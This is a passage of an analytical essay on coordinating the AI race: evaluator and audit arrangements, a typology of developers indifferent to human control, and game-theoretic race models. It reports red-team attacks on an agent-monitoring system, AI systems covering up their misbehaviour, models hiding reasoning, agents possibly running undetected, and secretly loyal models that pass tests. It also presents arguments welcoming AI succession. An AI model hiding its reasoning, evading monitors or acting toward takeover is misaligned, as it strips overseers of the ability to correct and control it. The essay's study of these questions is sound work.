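- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Nor does any of the four assessments appear to cover how OpenAI divides its computing power, which is what a pledge on speed would require. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Rivals would need exactly this kind of information to notice a hidden lead.

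Evaluators may also depend on the company they evaluate. Before METR started work there, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It still depends on the companies' goodwill, because they can withdraw access they promised voluntarily.

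### Audits from outside

In an audit, reviewers who need not work at the company check a developer's claims against documents, test results and interviews. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. It gave METR the full report and an internal critique of it, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its argument depended on.

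METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that the model could not hide its reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. So auditors can find weak arguments and get a company to fix them. They are less likely to find something the company wants to hide, because they mostly see what the company gives them.

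Audits can also come too late. METR published its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February 2026 report on May 8, and its review of the same section in the August report on November 5, according to its *Updates*. Each review came roughly three months after the report it examined, about as long as most companies have recently stayed in the lead. By the time an audit that slow shows that a company broke its word, the company may have overtaken its rivals.

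Regular audits of a whole company would help because they don't have to wait for a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents that several developers were using internally could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated. The AI Futures Project notes that the report did not quantify the risk, so it could not show whether a company had stayed below an agreed limit.

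### Reports from staff

Employees know things that no outsider would think to ask about. If a company told its engineers to record a training run as customer service, dozens of people might know, and any of them could report it. The AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce a rule on computing power, if the government punished cheating harshly.

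Employees are less useful as witnesses when none of them thinks anything is wrong. They may sincerely believe that a project is safety research when it mostly makes models more capable. Potential witnesses may also become fewer as AI takes over more of the research, since a secret project that once needed fifty engineers might need only three.

Some outside reviews already draw on what staff know. In its 2025 review, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Apollo, however, can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

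OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the company's stated reason was that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. thezvi does not judge whether the firings were justified, but worries that they will discourage others from speaking to evaluators. The three researchers say the new agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

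### Chip records and data center inspections

Auditors could compare a company's reports with records of chip use, which could show how much computing power each job used. Such records would reveal a large training run during a promised pause, but not whether a safety experiment was really about safety. Training can also look much like running a model for customers, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, as it does when serving customers.

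A company could falsify its records, so the AI Futures Project wants tools that make this difficult. Some chips have a protected area that can certify which program they are running. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method, could let a company prove a claim about its computing without revealing its code or data. The AI Futures Project thinks a company could defeat these tools only by tampering with the machines in its own data centers.

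The records could also be wrong without the company's knowledge. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee also found weaknesses in a similar exercise at Anthropic. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

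Inspectors in a data center could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install network taps, devices that record the data passing between machines. But inspectors could not find chips in a building they did not know about. They would also miss progress that comes from better ideas, since a company that learns to train the same model with half the computing power can make progress without new chips.

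The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement are enough within the United States. It thinks hardware checks are needed more in an agreement between countries, because a government can tamper with its own data centers or hide entire sites. In mid-2026 it still described these checks as yet to be developed, and recommended testing them before any agreement depended on them. Evaluators and audits have been used much more in practice.

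### Why it matters whether the developer is sincere

All these methods work better if the developer wants them to. Suppose a company has promised to spend at least 25% of its computing power on safety research, then finds that one of its safety projects mainly makes its models faster. If it cares about the purpose of the promise, it will move the project to another budget and tell the auditor. If it cares only about compliance, it will say nothing, and its records will look just as good.

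A developer that wants to keep AI under human control has its own reasons to find problems, so an evaluator who discovers that a model is hiding its reasoning helps that developer. A developer that does not value human control gains little from the discovery and may lose months if it has to fix the problem. It can keep every promise it made to its evaluators while showing them only what they ask for.

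Rivals who doubt a developer's sincerity therefore have reason to prefer limits they can measure. A limit on total risk would be closer to what they want, but it depends on the judgment of assessors, whom the AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure. A complete halt to training is much easier to check, because any training breaks the rule and nobody has to decide whether it was for safety.

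Easily measured limits also have drawbacks. A halt to all training would stop some useful safety research and keep a sincere developer from choosing the safest way forward. An insincere developer could still look for loopholes. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could use a pause to stockpile data for its next model while its engineers make existing models cheaper to run. That company would not have broken the rule, but it would come out of the pause ahead of a rival that had spent the time on safety.

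## What does it mean for a developer not to care about human control?

Four kinds of developer may neglect human control, but only the kind that is content for AI to take over does not care about losing that control.

| Developer | What it believes | What it wants | What loss of control would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | Loss of control is very unlikely | Useful, profitable AI that people control | As much as anyone, but it does not expect this to happen |
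| Risk-taker | Loss of control is a real danger | The prize for building very powerful AI | As much as anyone, and it knows this |
| Succession supporter | AI will or should take over from people | A capable and morally valuable successor | Nothing in itself, unless the successor is a bad one |
| Power-seeker | Whoever controls the strongest AI can rule | Control for itself alone | Everything, since an AI that nobody controls does not obey it either |

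These labels apply to whoever makes a company's decisions. A chief executive, a board and a research team may have different attitudes, and one person can hold several at once.

### The doubter

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for research behind modern AI, puts it at about 50%. Both figures come from a paper that the newsletter Faster, Please! quotes.

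LeCun gave his reasons in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because their ancestors competed for survival and rank. A machine has no such past, so it would want to dominate only if somebody gave it that goal.

This is a good argument against the idea that an AI will want power simply because it is clever. It is weaker against misalignment, which does not require a drive to dominate. The agent that ran to the coin's old spot was misaligned without any such drive, and a far more capable system could resist shutdown simply because being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal.

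Some doubters take very powerful AI seriously. In an older post, Hyperdimensional's *Let's talk about AI x-risk*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, described AI systems that could automate AI research and improve themselves. But he wrote that he did "not lose sleep" over the idea that such a system would want or be able to doom humanity.

A developer that doubts the danger will lose as much as everyone else if it is wrong, so convincing evidence of the danger would give it a reason to change course.

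### The risk-taker

A developer can accept a large risk from AI and still want to reduce it. Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that the chance of AI contributing to human extinction was about 10 to 20%, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026). He thinks that nobody can realistically stop the technology, and that it is therefore better to keep building it and hope for abundance. *Elon Musk on AI* (Garcia, 2026) reports that in the same interview he proposed that rival companies review each other's frontier models before release.

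A developer might take the risk because the benefits could be so large. Sam Altman has called the good case "just so unbelievably good" and the bad case "lights out for all of us", as quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026). If the risk of disaster is 20%, the gamble breaks even when the benefits are worth a quarter of what a disaster would destroy. Someone who expects AI to end disease and poverty may value the benefits at far more than that. But the developer can expose everyone else to the same 20% risk without their permission.

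A company may also race out of fatalism, because it would face the danger even if it stepped aside, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Musk also told The Economist that people would probably lose meaningful control within about ten years. Since he puts the chance of extinction at only 10 to 20%, he must think people would probably survive the loss of control. So we can't tell from someone's estimate of extinction risk how likely they think loss of control is, or how much they would mind it.

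### The succession supporter

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, is the best-known researcher to welcome AI as humanity's successor. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why he considers succession inevitable:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should work.
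2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. The first step in his argument is the coordination problem. If governments and developers could agree on a limit and enforce it, the third step would no longer be certain. The argument also does not show that succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly.

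He also welcomes it as a stage in the history of the universe. He told Patel that dust became stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things reproduce without understanding how their own intelligence works, but people are now designing minds that they can understand and improve. He thinks people should be proud of "giving rise to this great transition in the universe". He is also more open to change because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad".

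Sutton also has a moral objection to controlling AI. He argues that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he compares the politics of AI with the politics of people, and in both he rejects centralized control based on fear in favor of decentralized cooperation.

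Wall Street Journal writer David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He thought human extinction would be OK if people were really keeping the universe from being the best it could be. But he told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". These positions conflict if most people refuse to be replaced.

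### Page, the accelerationists and the worthy successor

Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view. The best-known evidence is a quarrel at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, where Page is said to have called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes Business Insider's account of it. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) reports that Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates a quarrel over whether AI could replace people to Musk's birthday in 2013.

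Much of what the public knows about Page's view comes from Musk, who fell out with him, but Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) gives a separate account. According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He also thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free, as Torres (2025) relates in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Page may therefore have doubted the danger as well as supported succession.

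Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. A website promoting it describes progress driven by technology and markets as inevitable and expresses faith in the process of adaptation. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a passage from the site that says, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." On this view, the reason to accept succession is trust in the process of adaptation, whatever it produces.

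Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective and would not accept an AI that was merely powerful. He wants developers to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself", as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society. According to Torres, Faggella considers this ultimately the only moral aim of AGI.

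The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres also quotes, argues that the Earth can support only a limited number of beings. If artificial creatures could have better lives than people with the same resources, he thinks it would be right to create them instead of more humans. This conclusion depends on comparing lives without giving extra weight to one's own species.

### The case against succession

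Alexander's main reply is that supporters of succession may not get the successor they imagine. He contrasts an optimistic story, in which AIs have hopes, make art, argue about philosophy and remember people fondly, with a pessimistic one, in which an AI without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He could accept something close to the first story, but sees no reason to expect it by default.

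He is most worried about consciousness. If only a few kinds of information processing produce it, an AI could outcompete people without experiencing anything, and a universe without experience might have no value. He also asks whether millions of copies of one model would be individuals or parts of a hive mind. Music may come from quirks of the human brain that a system designed for one goal would lack.

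Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Altman guessed that people would either be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) Truthdig's critic considers merging another form of human extinction. Alexander doubts that it would work for long. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of people and chess programs could beat programs alone, but today the human adds nothing.

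Alexander would not accept a successor just because it was conscious and cultured. He imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He argues that people would be right to resist, however intelligent the aliens were, just as nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting colonists to wipe them out. He thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the newcomers' superiority. He would be most willing to accept a successor that did not take over by force.

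A peaceful replacement is harder to reject on these grounds. *Why I am not a successionist* argues instead that people may reasonably prefer a future with their own descendants, even if another species would create more total value. In its example, chimps breed llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilize the chimps, and take over the planet. The result may be morally impressive, but the chimps have reason to object. This disagreement is about values, whereas Alexander's worry about consciousness is partly a factual question that research might answer.

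Patel objected to Sutton's idea that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would gladly hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Parents try to teach their children honesty and decency without planning their whole lives, and Patel suggested doing the same with AI. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on.

### Handing over control without dying out

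Many people in AI expect or want a milder outcome than extinction, in which AI decides humanity's future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) found that this "handoverism" is common in San Francisco, while support for human extinction is rare. One person who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that benevolent AI rule was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists. He was more afraid that everyone would die.

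Alexander leans toward a handover. In a recent essay that Teslo quotes, he says he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project co-wrote, also describes a future in which people willingly give power to trustworthy AIs.

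The research organization Forethought makes a philosophical case for letting AIs that pursue the good make decisions. It argues that such AIs need only do better than people otherwise would, that the future is likely to fall far short of its potential by default, and that human values will change greatly even without AI. As a compromise, it suggests that current human values could govern nearby space while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible.

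An irreversible handover to AI is a loss of human control even if people choose it. But its supporters want to keep control until they can trust the AI, so an accidental loss before then would defeat their purpose. A developer that plans such a handover may work as hard on alignment as one that wants people to stay in charge forever. The two would act differently only once the first decided that its AI was ready. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent, and where most of humanity would consent to the handover.

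### The power-seeker

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting this needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. If AI systems can do their work, the group no longer needs their cooperation.

They identify three dangers. The head of a company or government might replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone might train a model to hide its true loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests and passes the loyalty on to the models it helps build. A few people might keep the best AI for planning, hacking or weapons design to themselves.

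A power-seeker cares a great deal about keeping AI under control, because a secretly loyal model is useful only if it does what its master wants. A misaligned model could act against its master as well as everyone else. But the power-seeker does not value other people's ability to correct the AI, shut it down or decide what to use it for, and if only one person can do these things, everyone else has lost control.

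No head of a leading developer has announced such a plan, but fear of one helped start the present race. According to Thier's account of Isaacson's biography, Musk urged Demis Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google because he did not want Page to control the future of AI. Google bought the company in 2014, and Musk then helped found OpenAI as what he called a "countervailing force". Rivals of a company founded for this reason cannot easily tell whether its founders want to prevent one person from controlling AI or want that control themselves.

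### What the people in charge believe

Nobody appears to have published a survey of executives and board members at leading developers on whether they would mind losing control. In the surveys that Gan cites, researchers estimated how likely a catastrophe is, which is a different question. The remaining evidence is public statements, second-hand reports and what companies do.

Most public statements by AI leaders express concern. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* reports that in 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them have since supported pacing AI development. The paper in Faster, Please! reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk have put the odds of catastrophe at about 10 to 25%, while their companies have kept building.

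Some people below the top leadership of AI companies are also concerned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Fortune (2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers commonly give odds of 10 or 20%, and sometimes far more.

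Among the heads of frontier developers, Musk has come closest to publicly supporting succession. In a 2014 tweet, quoted at the start of Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital intelligence. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres, Ball and the AI critic Gary Marcus both took him to mean that machines should succeed people.

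The post does not say that people should disappear. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk still expresses concern about safety. But eight months earlier, thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) concluded from an interview that Musk would be content if AIs were conscious and intelligent, whether or not people survived.

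Second-hand reports suggest that few people support succession, but that some of them are influential. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that the few people who believe AI should replace humanity hold positions of great influence. The writer Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she did not think this belief was common in AI companies, though she had met someone at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge in the future. Parekh thinks that more of the important people building AI favor a handover than most outsiders realize.

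Torres gives a much higher estimate, calling support for human extinction close to mainstream in Silicon Valley. But this estimate includes people who want humans to become digital beings and people who would accept extinction only under extreme conditions. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres notes that many of these people reject succession by separate AIs and want future beings to be extensions of themselves. They might object if a company lost control of its AI.

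The people best known for welcoming succession do not run the leading companies. Page no longer runs Google, and Musk's xAI is not among the leaders. Sutton works at Keen Technologies, a smaller company that aims to build AGI, according to the podcast page for Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. An openly indifferent leader is therefore unlikely at present, but leads are short and people can keep their views private.

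### Why outsiders can hardly tell them apart

The payoffs used earlier show how different motives can lead to the same decision. In that example, winning the race alone was worth 5, restraint by both companies 3, and loss of control 0. Each row below changes one number for a company that sees a 60% chance of loss of control if it alone cuts safety. The values are again made up.

| Developer | What is different | Value of cutting safety alone | Value of mutual restraint |
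|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned developer | Nothing | 2 | 3 |
| Doubter | Sees a 10% chance of losing control | 4.5 | 3 |
| Risk-taker | Values winning at 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Succession supporter | Values loss of control at 4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Power-seeker | Values mutual restraint at 1, because it must share power | 2 | 1 |

All four unconcerned developers cut safety even if their rival does not. The concerned developer is in a stag hunt, so it cuts safety only if it expects its rival to. In a race where everyone expects the others to cut safety, all five developers cut it.

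A developer's conduct is just as ambiguous. thezvi reports that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk dismissed safety teams as powerless and said safety was everyone's job. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that the engineer Devin Kim claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 for warning that it was neglecting the safety of its chatbot. Even if a court agrees with Kim, xAI's managers could have doubted the danger, accepted it, or been in a hurry to catch up.

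Statements are no more reliable, because every kind of developer has reasons to express concern. A doubter may want to reassure customers and regulators. A risk-taker may be sincerely afraid, and a succession supporter may want safety research so that the successor turns out well. A power-seeker can argue that AI is too dangerous for anyone else to have. In an essay for his firm a16z, Marc Andreessen compares some advocates of AI regulation to the bootleggers who profited from the prohibition of alcohol. He invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in casting doubt on the advocates' motives.

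Even a promise to prevent human extinction can mean different things. Torres points out that some people count digital successors as part of "humanity". They could honestly make that promise while expecting the human species to die out. A promise that people will always be able to shut an AI down would be clearer, though it still wouldn't specify which people.

The most telling evidence of whether a developer cares about human control would be how it acted if its rivals had verifiably stopped and it could slow down without falling behind. A developer that cared would slow down too. If it kept racing, competition would not explain its choice. No frontier developer has yet been in that situation.

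## Can coordination survive a leader that does not care about human control?

Coordination can survive a leader that does not value human control, but only if the leader believes the danger is real and a loss of control would also destroy what it does value.

### The least restrained company sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals who all fear a catastrophe but may differ in how much risk they will take to win. It introduces the model with a story about Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 Compton heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. He recalled thinking that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending humanity, but he was later willing to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

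Each company in the model decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Restraint makes a catastrophe less likely but the product weaker. The least restrained company sets the risk for everyone, because a catastrophe at one company destroys them all. If there is no catastrophe, the companies compete for a prize, and a stronger product has a better chance of winning it. The contest sensitivity determines how much extra strength improves that chance. At a sensitivity of 2, a product twice as strong as its only rival wins 80% of the time.

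A catastrophe costs each company 1, and *v* is the value of winning on the same scale. A company with a *v* of 0.1 therefore fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants the prize. Compton's first reaction corresponds to a *v* of 0. With *n* companies and a contest sensitivity of *c*, the companies can settle at a given level of restraint only if

*c* × *v* × (*n* − 1) / (*n*² + *n* × *v*) ≤ survival elasticity

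Only the highest *v* among the companies affects this condition. The left side reflects what the company with that *v* gains by loosening its restraints slightly. The survival elasticity reflects what the company risks. It is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when the restraints become 1% looser.

With two companies and a sensitivity of 2, the left side is *v* / (2 + *v*). In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restraints are. The last column gives the lowest risk at which the two companies can settle under that assumption.

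| Value of winning to the most reckless company | Left side of the condition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 45% |
| Grows without limit | Tends to 1 | Tends to 50% |

A careful company cannot lower this risk by itself. Suppose its *v* is 0.1 and its rival's is 1. If it keeps the restraints that would have meant a 4.5% risk, it wins only 3% of the time instead of 50%, and the risk stays at 25%. So it loosens its restraints too, and in equilibrium both companies are equally reckless. For the same reason, dropping all restraint is always another equilibrium.

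The risk in the last row stops at 50% because a catastrophe also takes away the prize, so even a company that fears nothing else has to survive to win. Polborn does not consider a prize that survives the catastrophe, but the same payoffs imply that such a company would then drop all restraint.

Fear of a catastrophe does not guarantee a low risk either. At a contest sensitivity of 30, a slight advantage nearly decides the outcome, and two companies with a *v* of only 0.1 settle at a 42% risk.

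Polborn finds that, when no company values winning more than it fears a catastrophe, risk is highest with two companies. With more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat them all. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, find that risk rises with the number of companies, because in their model each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Even in Polborn's model, a newcomer reduces risk only if it is as careful as the others. Five companies with a *v* of 0.1 settle at a risk of about 3%, but if one of the five has a *v* of 1, the risk is 21%.

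### A leader that feels no danger

Models of the AI race usually give every company something to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both players lose the same amount from ruin, and leaves unequal losses to later research. The calculations below change that assumption. They extend two published models, and neither paper contains these results.

The earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh used an α of 2, a β of 1, a safety speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. Here the values are the same, but the leader expects no loss from a catastrophe, either because it thinks there is no hazard or because a catastrophe would not hurt it. The table gives the value of the leader's business as a multiple of its current profit if no company ever changes speed.

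| | Follower paces | Follower races | Follower stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader races** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Leader paces** | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The leader does better by racing whatever the follower does. It gets 0.5 if both race and 0.4 if both pace, so it has no reason to accept mutual pacing, and the threat of renewed racing does not deter it. The follower's most generous promise would be to stop completely for as long as the leader paces. That is worth 0.5 to the leader, the same as an all-out race, so even this gives it no reason to slow down.

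The hazard remains even though the leader ignores it. If the true hazard rate is 0.9 per period, the chance of a catastrophe in the first period is 59%. The follower cannot reduce that risk by pacing, because it comes from the leader's AI.

The other extension uses the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the follower tempts the leader to cut safety. Their leader is ahead by 0.3, and the enmity is 0.5. The extension assumes that an indifferent company gets 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing, whether or not there is a disaster, and that safety has at least a small cost.

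An indifferent follower will overtake whenever it can, even if that means having no safety. Its capability is 0.7, so it can win if the leader's score falls below 0.7. A leader that cares about human control must therefore keep its safety level at 0.3 or lower to stay ahead. An indifferent leader chooses a safety level of 0 even without pressure from the follower, because safety has a drawback and no benefit for it, and disaster is then certain.

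| Who is indifferent | Safety level with a lead of 0.3 | Safety level with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 1 |
| Follower only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Leader | 0 | 0 |

A larger lead makes a caring leader safer but has no effect on an indifferent one. Sharing the prize also stops working. In the earlier example, the prize-sharing pledge that Bova and colleagues study raised the safety level from 0.6 to 0.96 because it made losing better relative to disaster. An indifferent follower does not make that comparison, and it still prefers winning, now worth 0.8, to losing, now worth 0.55, so the leader's safety level stays at 0.3.

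An indifferent leader's choice of zero safety depends on the assumptions. If safety required no sacrifice, such a leader would have no reason to prefer one winning safety level to another. And if the sacrifice is small, a very small stake in avoiding disaster can be enough to make the leader choose some safety. Suppose a safety level of 0.6 means giving up 2% of the prize. It lowers the chance of disaster by 60 percentage points, so the leader does better with it than with no safety if a disaster would mean losing the equivalent of more than about 3% of the prize.

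### Losing by the loss of control

A leader that does not care about human control can still have a lot to lose. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, hold back only to protect their profits.

Polborn gives a historical example of restraint without good intentions. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear chain reaction would stop. Speer wrote that Hitler disliked the thought of the Earth under his rule turning into a glowing star, and that this contributed to his decision not to pursue the bomb.

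What matters, then, is how much of the leader's aims would survive a loss of control. This share can be added to Fudenberg and Koh's example. Call it *q*, and let *h* be the hazard the leader believes in. After a loss of control, the leader keeps a fraction *q* of the value it would have had from racing on safely. A mutual race is then worth

(1 + 0.5 × *q* × *h*) / (2 + *h*)

times its current profit, while mutual pacing is still worth 0.4. The next table shows how large a hazard the leader must believe in before it prefers pacing. The yearly figures again assume that a period is ten years.

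| Share of the leader's aims that survives | Hazard per period | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.73 | 7% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 13% |
| 70% | 4 | 40% |
| 80% or more | No hazard is enough | No hazard is enough |

The limit is 80% because a safe race is worth 0.5 to the leader, and 80% of 0.5 is 0.4. A leader that keeps that much would not prefer pacing even if it expected to lose control tomorrow.

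A leader that seeks profit has a reason to protect human control only if losing control would end its profits. That seems certain if everyone dies, but people might also lose control while the economy keeps running. A company whose AI systems nobody can shut down could keep selling their services for years, and its shareholders might even grow richer at first. A leader that expects this has a *q* well above zero, even though it only wants money.

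### Doubters and risk-takers

A doubter would lose everything, so its *q* is zero, but it underestimates the hazard *h*. If the true hazard is 1.2 and the doubter thinks it is 0.4, it races. It would still race if its rival promised mutual pacing, because it values a race at 0.42 and mutual pacing at only 0.4. It would slow down if its rival promised to stop completely, since pacing would then be worth 0.5. But even a rival that knows the true hazard would be worse off making that promise (0.29) than racing (0.31).

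Evidence of the danger could also change the doubter's mind, but it may come too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two companies that are level with each other refuse to stop if safety would need more than about 15 months to catch up. Since capability grows twice as fast as safety when both race, the gap gets that large after about 15 months of racing above the threshold. A doubter that changes its mind in the first year will still want to wait for safety, but one that takes two years will keep racing even though it accepts that the danger is real.

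*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler rule for when belief in the danger is enough. It compares how good winning is (*W*) with how bad doom is (*D*), both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Two rivals can keep a mutual pause if each thinks the chance that a winner's AI causes doom is at least

*W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a leader thinks doom is as bad as winning is good, it has to put the chance of doom at 50% for a pause to be worthwhile. If it thinks doom is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if 99 times as bad, 1%. So even a leader that strongly doubts the danger may agree to a pause if it takes the possible loss seriously, though one that puts the chance at exactly zero will not.

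The post treats the stated views of Western AI leaders as evidence that a pause is possible. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of doom at 10% or more, while Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have said only that it is not zero. These views make a pause possible only if the leaders also think doom is much worse than winning is good. For a risk-taker who sees a 20% chance of doom, it has to be at least four times as bad. One reader comments that winning could mean a great deal to an individual decision-maker, who might live almost forever if progress is fast but die of old age during a long pause.

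A risk-taking developer can still coordinate, because it would also lose the prize in a catastrophe. But it may insist on a level of risk that nobody else would choose. In Polborn's model, one company that values winning as much as it fears a catastrophe exposes everyone to a 25% risk, even if its rival would have settled for 4.5%.

### Succession supporters and power-seekers

For succession supporters, the answer depends on which successors they would accept. Someone who trusts whatever technological progress produces has a *q* close to 100% and will not prefer pacing, however high they estimate the danger to be. In the rule from the LessWrong post, *D* is then zero or negative, so a mutual pause could last only with a 100% chance of doom, or not at all.

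A supporter who wants a worthy successor has more to lose. If half of all uncontrolled AIs would be worthy and the rest worthless, *q* is 50%, and such a leader prefers pacing once it believes the hazard is above 1.33. If only one in ten would be worthy, the required hazard is 0.57, barely higher than for a company that would lose everything. Rivals could therefore cooperate with this leader, but only until it decided that its AI was ready to be a successor.

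A power-seeker would lose its power to an AI that nobody controls, so its *q* is zero. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a power-seeking leader facing an ordinary follower chooses a safety level of 0.6, as a caring leader does. But a power-seeking follower considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), which lowers the leader's safety level to 0.3. An indifferent follower has the same effect.

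Rivals can therefore expect a power-seeker to cooperate on methods that keep AI obedient and to resist any agreement that would leave others equally strong. The model's safety level also leaves out the harm a successful power-seeker would do. An AI that reliably obeys one person counts as safe in the model, even though everyone else has lost control.

### When rivals only suspect the leader

Companies may fail to coordinate because they wrongly think the leader is indifferent to human control. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

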